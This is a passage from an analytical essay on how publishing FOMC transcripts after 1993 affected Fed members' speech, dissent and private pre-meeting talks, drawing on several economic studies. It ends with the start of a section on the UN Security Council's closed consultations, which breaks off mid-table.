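Other researchers, including Egesdal, Gill and Rotemberg (2015), have also used software to study the transcripts. Woolley and Gardner (2017) found that the number of speakers per hundred words of transcript fell over the same years, which is consistent with longer turns. Acosta (2015) used a method related to the topic model that reduces word counts to a small number of dimensions. Hansen and colleagues object to all of this work, and to their own before-and-after results, because a comparison of averages cannot separate the effect of publication from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

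Other changes around 1993 could also have affected the record of what members said. Staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, and cutting small interjections would lower the count of statements even if nobody spoke differently. The economist John Taylor published his interest-rate rule in 1993, which may have made discussion more technical at central banks everywhere. The state of the economy also affects how members talk. In recessions, each member made about 1.6 more statements per policy discussion, a bigger change than the one after November 1993. Hansen and colleagues plotted attention to the topics most closely tied to the business cycle and found that it rose and fell with the economy, with no obvious break in 1993.

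### Comparing newcomers with veterans

To get around these problems, Hansen and colleagues used the prediction that publication should affect newcomers most. If newcomers changed their behavior more than veterans did, the difference would be harder to attribute to editors or recessions, which affected everyone on the committee. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had described the pressure on newcomers years earlier, saying that a young president with a career to make "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

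For each measure of speech they estimated an equation of this form:

speech = member's usual level + level at that meeting + η × experience + φ × experience × published

Here "published" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The member's usual level accounts for lasting differences between people. The level at that meeting accounts for whatever affected everybody that day, including the economy and the general fashion for technical language. The term with η accounts for how people change with experience, whether or not their words are published. φ then measures how much more or less a year of experience mattered once members expected publication.

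Experience means years in the Federal Reserve System, including years on its staff. Donald Kohn, for instance, joined the committee in 2002 after more than thirty years at the Fed, so outsiders already had a good idea of his ability. The measure suits Alan Blinder less well, because he arrived in 1994 with no years at the Fed but a strong academic reputation. He is not in the main sample, and where he appears, the term for his usual level should capture much of the difference.

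Members fell into two clusters about twenty years apart in experience, so Hansen and colleagues compared how two members with that gap responded to publication. In the policy discussion, φ is 0.082 statements per year of experience, so a newcomer's count fell by about 1.6 statements per meeting relative to a veteran's. The table expresses such differences as percentages of the average before publication.

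| Newcomers' change relative to veterans' | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +0.5% (not significant) | +17.3% (not significant) |
| Statements | −6.4% (not significant) | −33.7% |
| Questions | −3.3% (not significant) | −52.1% |
| Numbers cited | +48.1% | +77.8% |
| Time on data topics | +24.3% | +5.6% (not significant) |
| Concentration on a few topics | −4.7% (not significant) | +8.9% |
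| Similarity to the committee's topics | −1.4% to −7.0% | +0.4% to +5.5% (only the largest is significant) |
| Estimated likelihood of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers cited more figures and covered subjects that their colleagues did not, as we would expect if they were preparing more. In the policy discussion they still cited more figures, but they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and covered a narrower range of subjects. They seem to have delivered a prepared contribution and then stayed out of the argument. Hansen and colleagues interpret this pattern as a discipline effect and a conformity effect acting on the same people at the same meeting.

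The evidence that newcomers became more reluctant to dissent is weaker than the evidence that they talked less. The 3.5 percent rise in agreement in the last row is about three percentage points, which is not trivial when members disagreed with Greenspan in only about 15 percent of their responses. But that figure is an estimate based on topics. When Hansen and colleagues put Meade and Stasavage's record of who had disagreed into the same equation, the result pointed toward less dissent from newcomers, but the difference between newcomers and veterans was not significant. The 3.5 percent figure also depends on the number of topics. With 70 topics, the number that best predicted words in text the program had not seen, it fell to 1.3 percent and was no longer significant.

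### An imaginary reform in 1990

Newcomers' speech might already have been diverging from veterans' before anyone knew about the transcripts. To check, Hansen and colleagues ran the same comparison on only the meetings from January 1988 to October 1993, as if the Fed had begun publication in October 1990. If the method is sound, this placebo test should show no effect, because publication did not actually begin then.

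The researchers found only one significant difference among the many they tested using an imaginary reform. Newcomers used 53.8 percent more words in the policy discussion after it, relative to veterans. Word counts did not respond significantly to the real reform, so the researchers were not worried by this result and concluded that earlier trends did not drive their findings.

The other placebo estimates were not statistically significant, but some were large. After the imaginary reform, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 47.5 percent relative to veterans', close to the 48.1 percent rise after the real one. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to noise, and with more members in the sample the figure was 38.4 percent and still not significant. In the policy discussion, newcomers made 18.7 percent fewer statements and asked 24.3 percent fewer questions, both about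 half the size of the real effects and in the same direction. With fewer than six years of meetings, the test cannot rule out that an existing trend explains some of the change measured after the real reform.

Other results held up better. The imaginary reform had no effect on the estimated likelihood of agreeing with Greenspan (−0.1 percent). After it, newcomers spent less time on data topics in the economic discussion and covered slightly more subjects in the policy discussion, the opposite of what happened after the real reform.

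### Whether newcomers gained influence

If newcomers were better prepared but less willing to argue, their colleagues might have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring influence, assuming that when someone says something informative, others later take up the same subjects.

Within a meeting, they compared the subjects each member raised in the economic discussion with those every member raised in the policy discussion that followed. They credited the earlier speaker with more influence when the match was closer, and when it was with a member who was also influential. This definition is circular, but the mathematics for handling it is well known. Google's PageRank uses it to rank a web page by the links it receives from other well-ranked pages.

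A second version compared the policy discussions at consecutive meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, had written that policy often took shape over several meetings, with seeds "sown at one meeting and harvested at the next".

After November 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans. Their relative influence on the whole committee rose by 1.8 to 6.7 percent within a meeting, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between topics, and by 0.8 to 5.5 percent from one meeting to the next. Their relative influence on Greenspan's choice of subjects at the next meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 percent. Hansen and colleagues stress this last result because the committee at that time worked much like a group of advisers to one decision-maker.

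They conclude that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect. That conclusion is more favorable to publication than Meade and Stasavage's, and it rests almost entirely on this measure.

There is little reason to credit publication for the gain within meetings. The imaginary reform of 1990 was followed by gains of 2.4 to 7.8 percent, slightly larger than those after the real reform, though none of the gains after the imaginary reform was statistically significant. The evidence for a gain from one meeting to the next is stronger, because the imaginary reform was followed by changes of no more than about 1 percent in influence on the committee as a whole, and by small, inconsistent changes in influence on Greenspan.

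Some of the newcomers' apparent influence could be conformity. A committee tends to discuss much the same subjects from one meeting to the next, so a newcomer who sticks to the subjects already under discussion will also resemble the committee's discussion six weeks later, and the method will score this as influence. After 1993, newcomers narrowed the range of subjects they raised in the policy discussion and, on one measure, moved closer to their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues say that their findings do not show that monetary policy improved.

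### Other explanations for the newcomer results

Light editing is less of a problem when comparing newcomers with veterans, because the same staff edited everyone. It could still matter if newcomers made more of the small interjections that editors tend to remove, but cutting interjections cannot make people cite more numbers or speak longer.

Another possibility is that other members started to talk more like the academic economists President Clinton appointed to the board from 1994, among them Blinder and Janet Yellen. Hansen and colleagues had left these new arrivals out of the main sample. When they included everyone, newcomers' statements fell by 34.0 percent relative to veterans' and their questions by 54.3 percent, almost the same as before. Controlling for how many of a member's colleagues had doctorates made no difference.

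The researchers then dropped all the governors except Greenspan. The new academics were governors, and governors also had private conversations with the chair before meetings. The effects were larger among the presidents alone. Relative to veterans', newcomers' statements fell by 59.5 percent and their questions by 80.9 percent, while the numbers they cited in the policy discussion nearly tripled.

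The results held when Hansen and colleagues removed the four members who had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993 than the rest. They also held without the meetings from July 1993 to July 1994, when the committee had not yet decided what to do about future transcripts. One exception was newcomers' use of numbers in the policy discussion, where the effect shrank from 77.8 to 30.7 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Warsh, the current chair, had suggested in 2014 that inexperience might matter only in a member's first six months. Hansen and colleagues tested this by excluding each member's first four meetings. Newcomers' questions then fell by 37.2 percent instead of 52.1, but most of the results held.

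All of these checks use the same small group of people. The main sample has 920 observations but only 19 members, so a few unusual newcomers could account for much of the result. The results are similar across many versions of the analysis, so they do not depend on one technical choice, but they all come from a single committee.

### Whether members gave better advice

Fewer questions and more prepared speeches would matter less if members still reached the right conclusion. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate how often members did, using deliberations from 1970 to 2008 and a model of how a member decides what to recommend.

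In the model the economy is either in a boom, which calls for tighter policy, or in a recession, which calls for looser policy. Each member receives a private signal about which it is, and the signal is more reliable for some members than for others. Some members are experts who always know the state of the economy. The rest are imperfectly informed and want outsiders to believe that they are experts. Members also differ in whether they mind loosening in a boom more than tightening in a recession. Before 1993 outsiders see only the committee's decision, and afterwards they see what each member recommended.

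It is impossible to tell from a member's recommendations alone whether the member favors low rates out of conviction or for the sake of reputation. The 1993 change helps to separate the two motives because it altered what outsiders could see and presumably left members' convictions alone. By comparing behavior before and after the change, Iaryczower and colleagues estimated how much each member cared about reputation. They found that the typical governor was better informed than the typical president, leaned more toward low rates and cared more about reputation, though members varied a lot within both groups.

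They used these estimates to calculate how the committee would have performed throughout the period with and without publication. Publication led to more correct recommendations in recessions and fewer in booms. Over the whole sample, the committee did better with publication, provided that mistakes in booms and recessions are equally bad. Someone who worried more about letting inflation rise in a boom might prefer the old secrecy.

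In Iaryczower and colleagues' model, publication improved recommendations because members who expected outsiders to read their views hid their biases to look competent and neutral. Publication also made members, especially presidents, more inclined to contradict what the public expected, but this had a smaller effect. The model leaves out extra effort as a cause because, they argue, members already had strong staffs and important decisions to make, so publication would not have changed how hard they worked.

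Their findings on conformity complicate the earlier ones. They too found that dissent fell on average after 1993, but they separated agreement for the sake of appearances from agreement that arises because people see the same economy. The first kind was close to zero before 1993, then rose among governors and fell among presidents. Presidents also became more responsive to economic conditions in their own regions. These results can be consistent with those of Hansen and colleagues, who found their strongest effects among presidents by comparing new presidents with experienced ones. Presidents as a group could have grown more independent while the newest among them grew more cautious.

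These estimates depend heavily on the model. It divides the economy into booms and recessions, leaving out periods when the right policy was unclear, which is when discussion ought to be most useful. It also assumes that outsiders could see only the committee's decision before 1993, but the Fed was already publishing votes by name, so the model may overstate how much the transcripts revealed.

Some of the views that members hid may not have been biases. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) recorded the policy each participant preferred in meetings from 1966 to 1990 and the reasons they gave. They found that members disagreed largely because they held different beliefs about the effects of monetary policy, particularly how strongly it affects jobs and output. UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) adds that members who seemed tolerant of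 inflation often believed that reducing it would put a great many people out of work. The transcripts studied end before 1993, so they cannot show the effect of publication. But if a member who favored low rates had such a reason and kept quiet to look neutral, the committee missed an argument it needed to hear.

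## Whether the Fed's real debate moved to pre-meetings

A member who keeps quiet in a recorded meeting may already have argued their case in a colleague's office. Greenspan, quoted by Swank and colleagues, predicted that publication would encourage "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions", with the meetings themselves "merely announcing already agreed-upon positions". Members who had not talked beforehand might arrive with their minds made up.

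David Mullins, the Fed's vice chairman, had a similar worry. He told the House Banking Committee on 19 October 1993 that fear of headlines could push policy "onto the sidelines, where fewer people can participate", and that the public might then learn less than before (Mullins 1993).

In testimony six days earlier, Greenspan (1993) had warned of a different loss, that new ideas would disappear and meetings would become "nearly unproductive". But someone still hears an idea that moves to a private conversation, so the loss depends on who takes part and what the people left out would have added.

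Officials were already used to conferring before a public event. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fed's Secretive Decisions Need `Sunshine'*, Greenspan met some of the presidents the evening before the 19 October hearing, and again at breakfast, to settle what to do about the transcripts. It is harder to establish whether publishing the transcripts led members to confer about interest rates before meetings.

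### Two governors and a president

Swank and colleagues built a model of why members might do so. Their committee has two governors who work in the same building and a president who works elsewhere. They must decide whether to change the interest rate, and all three start out skeptical. Each then forms a private view of whether a change would do good. Able members' views are always right and weak members' views are right half the time, but nobody knows which kind he or she is.

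As in Visser and Swank's model, members want both to make a good decision and to look able. The public cannot tell whether the decision was right, so it compares what the members said, and agreement makes them look able.

Suppose that half of all potential members are able. If the public could read everyone's honest statements, it would put the chance that a particular governor is able at:

| What the three members say | Chance that the governor is able |
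|---|---|
| All three agree | 0.64 |
| The governor and one colleague agree, and the other differs | 0.50 |
| The governor disagrees with both colleagues | 0.17 |

The lone dissenter does badly because he or she can be able only if both colleagues were guessing and both guessed wrong.

Now suppose the governors privately disagree. If they say so in the meeting, the president will side with one of them. Each governor is equally likely to be in the majority, with a reputation of 0.50, or alone, with 0.17, so each can expect 0.33. If they meet beforehand and agree to say the same thing, the president will agree with them half the time. Each then gets 0.64 if the president agrees and 0.50 if not, for an expected 0.57. A pre-meeting has no downside for them, even if they find that they already agree.

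The president loses some of what the governors gain. When the governors disagree openly, one of them always agrees with the president, who gets 0.50. When they hide their disagreement, the president either joins a unanimous committee or stands alone, and gets 0.40 on average despite saying the same thing in both cases.

The decision can suffer as well. With these numbers, a change is 75 percent likely to be right if two of the three views are favorable. If that is enough to justify acting, the president's view should decide the matter whenever the governors are split, which happens in 37.5 percent of meetings. But Swank and colleagues show that governors who have agreed on a common line will oppose a change when they are split, since mistakenly leaving the rate alone does less harm than mistakenly changing it. The president has a favorable view in half of these cases, so in nearly one meeting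 in five the committee leaves the rate alone when the evidence favored changing it. The governors accept these worse decisions only if they care enough about their reputations. If a change requires all three views to be favorable, a split between the governors is already reason enough to leave the rate alone, and hiding the split does not make the decision worse.

These figures assume that the public does not suspect a pre-meeting. If it does, it will trust the governors' agreement less. Suppose a change requires all three favorable views, and the public knows that governors who disagree will jointly oppose it. Joint support then still means that both governors favored the change, and it gives them 0.57 on average. Joint opposition may conceal a split, and it gives them 0.44 (0.43 by the paper's printed formula, which seems to contain a misprint). That is still better than the 0.33 they would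 get from disagreeing openly, if the public took an open split at face value.

Suspicion therefore weakens the motive for a pre-meeting but does not remove it. It also makes supporting a change look better than opposing one, so governors who care a great deal about their reputations will sometimes back a change that the evidence does not justify.

The 2006 paper concluded that publication does not benefit the public if it moves the discussion elsewhere. If the president could attend the pre-meeting, the whole debate would move there, and the transcript would show only unanimous support. When the president is left out, readers can at least see where the president differed from the governors.

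Two of the three economists later judged transparency somewhat more favorably. *Is Transparency to no avail?* (Swank and Visser, 2007) examines which private deals would hold once members were back on the record. A pre-meeting has no voting rule, so prestige, seniority and persuasiveness may decide the outcome, but any member can break the deal in the formal meeting. Breaking it damages the member's reputation, so it is worthwhile only if it changes the decision, and the member who cares least about reputation has the most reason to try. Members have more reason to break a deal when the agreed decision is worse, so having to repeat the deal on the record limits how bad it can be. Swank and Visser (2013), in *Is Transparency To No Avail?*, therefore concluded that transparency does not improve accountability but might improve the decision.

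They also considered a public that can eventually tell whether a decision was right, as readers of five-year-old transcripts usually can. Even then, members want to meet beforehand, because pooling their views makes each more likely to say something that turns out to be correct. A long delay before publication would therefore not remove their reason to meet.

### Which members stopped dissenting

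If the governors settled their differences privately after 1993, their disagreements should have vanished from the transcripts, while the presidents, who worked in twelve other cities, should have gone on disagreeing in the meeting. Swank and colleagues separated the two groups when they counted dissent among voting members. The presidents' figures are the totals minus the governors' figures.

| Dissents | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
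|---|---|---|---|
| Governors, voiced | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Presidents, voiced | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors, voting | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents, voting | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Empty seats on the board do not explain the fall in dissent among governors. Five presidents vote at each meeting, so they should account for about 160 of the 320 or so responses in each period, leaving about 160 for the governors. On that basis, the share of responses voicing dissent fell from about 10 percent before 1993 to 3 percent afterwards among governors, and from about 19 percent to 14 percent among presidents.

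Pre-meetings could also explain why dissenting votes fell, even though votes were already public. If the governors had worked out a common position with Greenspan the day before, they would have had less reason to argue or vote against him in the meeting.

The figures are still thin evidence. If voiced dissents had fallen in the same proportion in both groups, chance would produce a gap this large in the expected direction about one time in ten. Even that calculation treats dissents as independent, though one governor may account for several. The model also predicts that the president will speak honestly with or without a pre-meeting, so it does not explain why presidents dissented less too.

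Longer records show that the change among governors lasted. Thornton and Wheelock (2014) compiled every dissent since 1936 in *Making sense of dissents*. Using their record, Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020) report in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy* that presidents dissented 241 times between 1957 and 2013 and governors 208 times. Only four of the governors' dissents came after 1993, compared with 72 of the presidents'. Before 1994, governors had dissented more often than presidents, by 204 to 169.

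Calomiris and Mamaysky believe that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, but they infer this largely from how governors vote and speak. They also cite Cannon (2015), who found that governors cut back their comments after 1993 more than presidents did.

The decline in governors' dissents may have begun before 1993. In *Governance and Diversity* (2024), Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, counts 63 dissents by governors in the 1980s, a little over six a year. From 1989 to 1992 there were four a year. The early 1980s were unusual because inflation and unemployment were both very high, and Thornton and Wheelock found that dissents rose sharply under those conditions. They found no link between dissent and either measure at other times, so a calmer economy cannot easily explain why governors almost completely stopped dissenting.

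### What Laurence Meyer described

Meyer, who joined the board in 1996, described private talks with Greenspan, then the chair, in a 2004 memoir that both Hansen and colleagues and Swank and colleagues quote. In the week before an FOMC meeting, Greenspan's assistant would call to make an appointment. Greenspan would then come to the governor's office and explain his view of the economy and which way he was "leaning" on interest rates. Meyer wrote that Greenspan did this to make sure he had the votes.

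After a while Greenspan stopped the visits and instead used the Board's Monday meeting, held the day before the FOMC met. The governors questioned one another as they went along, and Meyer called it "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's meeting, where members gave "prepackaged presentations". The Reserve Bank presidents did not attend the Monday meeting.

This is close to what Greenspan predicted and to the model, in which the governors talk first and then face the president. It is good evidence that some of the real discussion in the late 1990s took place where no FOMC transcript would record it.

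Meyer's account is weaker evidence about the cause. He arrived more than two years after the committee learned of the transcripts, so he could not say from experience whether the visits had started because of them. The motive he gave also differed from the one in the model. A chair who wants to be sure of his votes has good reason to visit his colleagues whether or not anyone will read the discussion.

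Meyer's one comparison with earlier years was secondhand. In a footnote that Swank and colleagues quote in their 2007 paper, he wrote that he had been told presentations "used to be more spontaneous and interactive". He thought members had started writing them out so that their remarks would read well five years later, and he soon did the same.

Swank and colleagues use these scripts as evidence against herding. A member reading a prepared text can't easily copy earlier speakers, so if herding were the main effect of publication, members should have used fewer scripts after 1993. That is a reasonable objection to herding as the whole explanation. But a member can write a script without agreeing on it with anyone, so the scripts are not evidence of pre-meetings either.

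In a later example that Blinder described, members vetted drafts of the committee's statement before the meeting toward the end of Greenspan's chairmanship. But the Fed issued the statement on the day of the decision and investors studied every word of it, so members would have had a reason to negotiate the text in advance even without transcripts.

### Reasons to doubt that publication was the cause

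Governors valued a united front long before 1993. Frederick Schultz, vice chairman of the Fed around 1980, said "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public", a remark that Swank and colleagues quote from a 1988 book. He was describing an arrangement much like the one Meyer found. Governors did not always close ranks, since they cast dozens of dissenting votes in the 1980s. Still, if they were already meeting on their own, publication may have made them rely more on that habit.

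Hansen and colleagues doubt that pre-meetings played an important role. They point first to the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, which requires federal bodies to announce their meetings and, with some exceptions, to make decisions in public view. The FOMC maintains that the Act does not bind it, but it follows similar rules while keeping its meetings closed. Hansen and colleagues say that the Act prohibits a pre-meeting of the whole committee. Staff and former members told them that the committee took this seriously, and the transcripts include discussions of how to notify the public when members had decided to start a meeting a day early.

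The Sunshine Act restricts large private gatherings much more than private conversations. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out one-on-one talks, and that individual governors did talk to the chair before meetings. A chair who visits six governors separately can learn what they all think and tell each of them what the others have said. These visits could serve much of the purpose of a pre-meeting without the committee gathering.

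Their other argument is that most private talk before meetings took place among people in the Board's buildings in Washington, so if it explained the changes in the transcripts, those changes should be weaker among presidents. The comparison of newcomers and veterans showed that they were stronger. This is good evidence that publication changed how people spoke for reasons other than pre-meetings. It does not show that the governors' debate stayed in the meeting, because publication could have made new presidents more cautious and also made governors more eager to settle matters on Monday.

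The committee began holding fewer conference calls at about the same time, with 27 in the four years before November 1993 and 8 in the four years after. The number that dealt with monetary policy fell from 16 to 5. Five of the 27 earlier calls took place in October 1993 and were about the dispute over transcripts. Staff did not transcribe every call, but many left some record. Members may have replaced these calls with private ones, or they may have had less need to confer between meetings. Hansen and colleagues found that in many of the calls Greenspan mostly passed on information, so fewer calls need not mean less debate.

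The board's membership also changed as President Clinton's first appointees arrived in 1994 and some governors who had voted in the earlier years left. The departure of a few frequent dissenters could explain much of the fall from 16 dissenting votes to two. Greenspan had also been chairman longer and may have found it easier to persuade colleagues. By Meyer's time, members expected one another to support the majority view once it was clear, and Meyer never cast a dissenting vote.

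In *Dissenting Votes* (2008), Donald Kohn, then a governor, offered an explanation that did not involve the transcripts. He wrote that presidents have their own staffs to help them prepare a different view, whereas governors share a staff and a building with the chair and so have more chance "to influence and be influenced by the Chairman". This helps explain why governors would dissent less than presidents, but governors already shared that staff and building when they dissented more often. It can explain the change only if something after 1993 made governors use those opportunities more, and the transcripts are one candidate.

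### The governors start dissenting again

The governors' long run without a dissent ended with no change to the rule on transcripts. At the start of 2024, no governor had dissented since Mark Olson in September 2005, according to Englund Macro's *Dissents by Fed governors went out of fashion around 1995* (2024). Michelle Bowman dissented in September 2024 because she wanted a smaller rate cut. In July 2025 she and Christopher Waller both dissented, the first time two governors had done so since 1993, according to RISMedia.

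Reuters reporter Dan Burns counted in April 2026 that Stephen Miran, who joined the board in September 2025, had dissented at each of his first six meetings. In October and December 2025 Miran wanted a bigger cut, while Kansas City Fed president Jeff Schmid dissented because he wanted none, and Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee joined Schmid in December, according to Morningstar's *Just how divided is the Fed?*. Several presidents without a vote also signaled that they opposed the December cut, which Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) treated as a sign of how divided the Fed had become.

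At the April 2026 meeting four members dissented, the most in 34 years. Miran wanted lower rates, and three Reserve Bank presidents objected to a hint in the statement that the next move would probably be a cut. In July 2026, at Warsh's second meeting as chair, three members voted against the decision. Kitco's *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026) reported that no new chair had faced so many dissents so early since 1970.

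Publishing transcripts therefore does not by itself stop governors from dissenting. They knew in both 2005 and 2025 that outsiders would read their words after five years. The differences in 2025 were who sat on the board, how much they disagreed about the economy, and who was paying attention. President Trump had appointed Bowman, Waller and Miran, and he was publicly demanding lower rates when they voted for them. Waller defended open disagreement as the point of having a committee, and in November 2025 he predicted "the least groupthink you've seen from the FOMC in a long time", in remarks quoted in William Blair's *Dissent at the Fed and What Will Happen in 2026*. The votes do not show how much each of the three acted from conviction and how much from a wish to please the president.

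Miran's dissents are hard to explain with the pre-meeting models. In Swank and Visser's account, breaking ranks leaves a member worse off, so a member should do it only to change the decision. Miran was outvoted six times in a row. His votes make more sense if some observers thought better of him for dissenting, a possibility the models leave out. With such an audience, a private talk with the chair may not produce a united front, however much the chair wants one.

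Private discussion may have continued even though dissent has returned. A chair who visits a governor may learn that the governor will vote no and be unable to prevent it.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The disclosure of the transcripts, the first same-day rate announcement and the arrival of new governors all happened within about a year of each other, so comparing totals from before and after cannot show which of them made the governors quieter.

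Appointment calendars would be the most direct evidence. If they showed that Greenspan began visiting governors, or did so much more often, soon after October 1993, the case that debate moved to pre-meetings would be far stronger. If they showed the same visits in 1989, the routine Meyer described was an old one. Calendars would not show what anyone said, but they would establish when the visits began or increased, which Meyer's memoir cannot.

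Following only the governors who served both before and after 1993 would also help. If they stopped dissenting, the arrival of more agreeable colleagues cannot be the main explanation. There were few such governors, so the result would depend heavily on one or two of them.

Researchers could also compare what governors said with what they privately believed. If governors' written economic forecasts differed as much after 1993 as before, but their remarks in the meeting became more alike, they would have been hiding their differences or resolving them beforehand. If the forecasts also became more alike, the governors may just have agreed more.

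It would still be hard to tell whether members had resolved a disagreement or hidden it. A governor who supports the chair on Tuesday may have been persuaded by a good argument on Monday or may have given up, and the transcript would look the same. Members could have learned as much from each other as they did before 1993, while historians learned less about how they did it. The presidents would be worse off either way, since they heard only the outcome of the governors' discussion and had no chance to influence it.

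### Newspapers and market newsletters

Researchers have already used calendars to study a different question in a later period. Vissing-Jorgensen (2020), in *Central Banking with Many Voices*, argues that Fed officials talk privately to journalists and to newsletters that sell policy intelligence to investors. She calls this a "quiet cacophony", alongside the better-known public one of speeches and interviews. Unlike pre-meetings, these conversations are with outsiders, but they also leave no official record and can influence the committee's later decisions.

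She argues that the committee dislikes seeming to change its mind. If investors expect a rate cut, members will be reluctant to disappoint them, so an official who can shift those expectations gains an advantage at the next meeting. The most persuasive way to shift them is to reveal something confidential, such as what colleagues think. Committee rules forbid that, and an official who did it in a speech would be caught, but an anonymous conversation avoids that problem.

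Vissing-Jorgensen models this with two officials who disagree. Between meetings, each can give the public an account of the committee's views slanted toward their own preference. If they disagree strongly enough and can slant their accounts far enough, both will talk. The slants cancel out, so investors get an accurate idea of the committee's average view, but the committee has less freedom to respond to news that arrives before the meeting. The officials face a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if neither talked, but neither wants to be the only one who stays silent.

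Vissing-Jorgensen found 114 FOMC documents from 1948 to 2013 that discuss leaks. Of these, 64 concern a recent or suspected leak and 44 the risk of one. Members often complained that they could not identify the source. To her knowledge, the only policymaker who has ever resigned over a leak is Lacker, the Richmond Fed president, who left in 2017 after admitting his part in a 2012 leak to the newsletter firm Medley Global Advisors.

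The rest of the evidence is more indirect. The economists Lucca and Moench found that between 1994 and 2011, US stocks rose by an average of half a percent in the 24 hours before scheduled FOMC announcements, when no news seemed to be arriving. Vissing-Jorgensen and two colleagues then found that stocks also did unusually well in the second, fourth and sixth weeks after an announcement. The three suspected leaks because these gains did not coincide with officials' speeches or the Fed's publications.

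She and Adair Morse next examined about 29,000 entries from the calendars of several governors for 2007 to 2018. In those same weeks, stocks rose more on days when governors had calls or meetings with Reserve Bank presidents. These conversations were also more common after days when investors expected large swings in the stock market, which suggests that the participants considered the conversations important.

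Stock prices can't be used to identify a leaker, and Lucca and Moench thought leaks were an unlikely explanation for their result. For leaks to explain it, the leaked news would have had to be good for stocks year after year. Vissing-Jorgensen and her colleagues reply that this is roughly what happened, because after 1994 the Fed was repeatedly more willing to support the economy than investors had expected. Their explanation fits the pattern, but it is still an inference from prices.

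The calendars also show that by 2007 presidents were in regular contact with individual governors, although they had not attended the Monday meetings that Meyer described. Hansen and colleagues treat the presidents as largely untouched by pre-meeting talk. That may be right for the 1990s, but nobody has published the calendars that would confirm it. Later calendars are also incomplete, because the Reserve Banks are not subject to the Freedom of Information Act and, when Vissing-Jorgensen was writing, only the New York Fed had published its president's calendar. Calls between two presidents could therefore have gone unnoticed.

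The habit of talking to outsiders predates the publication of transcripts. Documents mention leaks as early as 1948, and the Wall Street Journal was reporting the committee's decisions before anyone knew about the transcripts. Vissing-Jorgensen finds only a slight upward trend over the whole period, and her explanation depends on disagreement and market expectations, which would exist with or without transcripts.

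Leaks can also make officials tell each other less. Reserve Banks regularly send the Board requests to change the discount rate, the rate at which banks borrow from the Fed. These requests reveal what each Bank's leaders want. Vissing-Jorgensen cites a 1996 Washington Post article, written after a leak, that described how the Board kept the other Reserve Banks from learning which Bank had made a particular request.

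## How the Security Council's work moved into closed consultations

Few people doubt that the Security Council does most of its bargaining off the record, but diplomats and scholars disagree about why, and about how much the published record of public meetings contributed. In the Fed's case, economists still argue over whether the transcripts pushed its real debate into private offices at all.

### How a resolution reaches a vote

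Suppose the Council has to renew a peacekeeping mission. One member, known as the penholder, writes the first draft. Britain, France or the United States does this for most of the conflicts on the agenda. The penholder usually tries the text on a few other governments, often the other permanent members, before sending it to all fifteen. Diplomats who specialize in the subject then go through it line by line, in meetings and by email, and ambassadors take up whatever the specialists can't settle. When the penholder thinks the text has enough support, the Secretariat circulates it "in blue", the form in which members will vote on it. Members then vote and explain their votes at a public meeting. The verbatim record covers only that meeting.

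Council members used to finish their texts in consultations of the whole. Reid (1999), in an essay for the Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN, described members working on a draft for hours in the consultations room, then going next door to the chamber to adopt it at a public meeting that rarely lasted more than an hour. Outsiders invited to speak read their statements too late to change anything. A French representative said in 1994 that all the Council's work took place in informal meetings, even though these had "no official existence".

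Today members often use consultations to discuss what they have just heard in public. On 10 December 2025, two UN officials and the founder of the Window for Hope network briefed an open meeting on Afghanistan, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our December Forecast* (2026). Afghanistan, India, Iran and Kazakhstan also took part. The fifteen members then went into closed consultations, where the public could not hear them discuss the briefing.

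### The room beside the chamber

The rules the Council adopted in 1946 provide only for formal meetings, public or private. Members soon found some matters easier to settle in private conversation, as Sievers and Daws (2026) explain in *Attendance of the Secretary-General at the Security Council's closed consultations*, an update to their book on Council procedure. Until 1966 the Council had only eleven members, who could fit in the president's office near the chamber. For longer talks they used a small conference room or met at one another's missions. In 1978 the UN built a dedicated room for consultations next to the chamber. Japan had proposed the room, and West Germany paid for it. Reid gives the same date and treats the room's construction as the point at which consultations began to turn into an institution.

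According to Reid, Norway's representative warned during the 1946 debate on the rules that a Council unable to hold closed meetings would meet informally instead, with even greater secrecy. The Council could hold closed meetings from the start, but even these required a verbatim record, which informal talks did not.

The first study of consultations appeared in 1985. Its author, Loie Feuerle, had interviewed diplomats while an intern at a UN research institute, and Reid relies heavily on the results. One diplomat compared official meetings to performances of a play that members had written in consultations. Another source said that the president and assistants usually took notes, and thought this alone might keep members from speaking freely. By the mid-1980s, then, members were already doing the real work in private, although the Council was far less busy than it would soon become.

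### Counting consultations since 1988

Nobody knows how many consultations members held in the early decades. The United Nations' *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2019* starts its count in 1988 because earlier records are "not verifiable". Even the figure for 1994 is an estimate, according to a note on the chart *Security Council meetings and other proceedings, 1946-2022* from The Procedure of the UN Security Council.

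In the table below, the figures for 1988 to 1997 come from Reid, and those for 2006 come from Security Council Report's *Security Council Transparency, Legitimacy and Effectiveness* (2007). The later figures come from the UN, including its *Highlights of Security Council Practice 2023*, except those for 2018 and 2024, which are calculated. The 2018 figures are worked back from the percentage changes that the UN reported for 2019. The 2024 figures are the two-year totals in *Highlights of Slovenia's activities in the UN Security Council in December 2025* minus the 2025 figures, and they assume that Slovenia attended everything.

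| Year | Formal meetings | Consultations | Consultations per formal meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 55 | 62 | 1.13 |
| 1993 | 171 | 252 | 1.47 |
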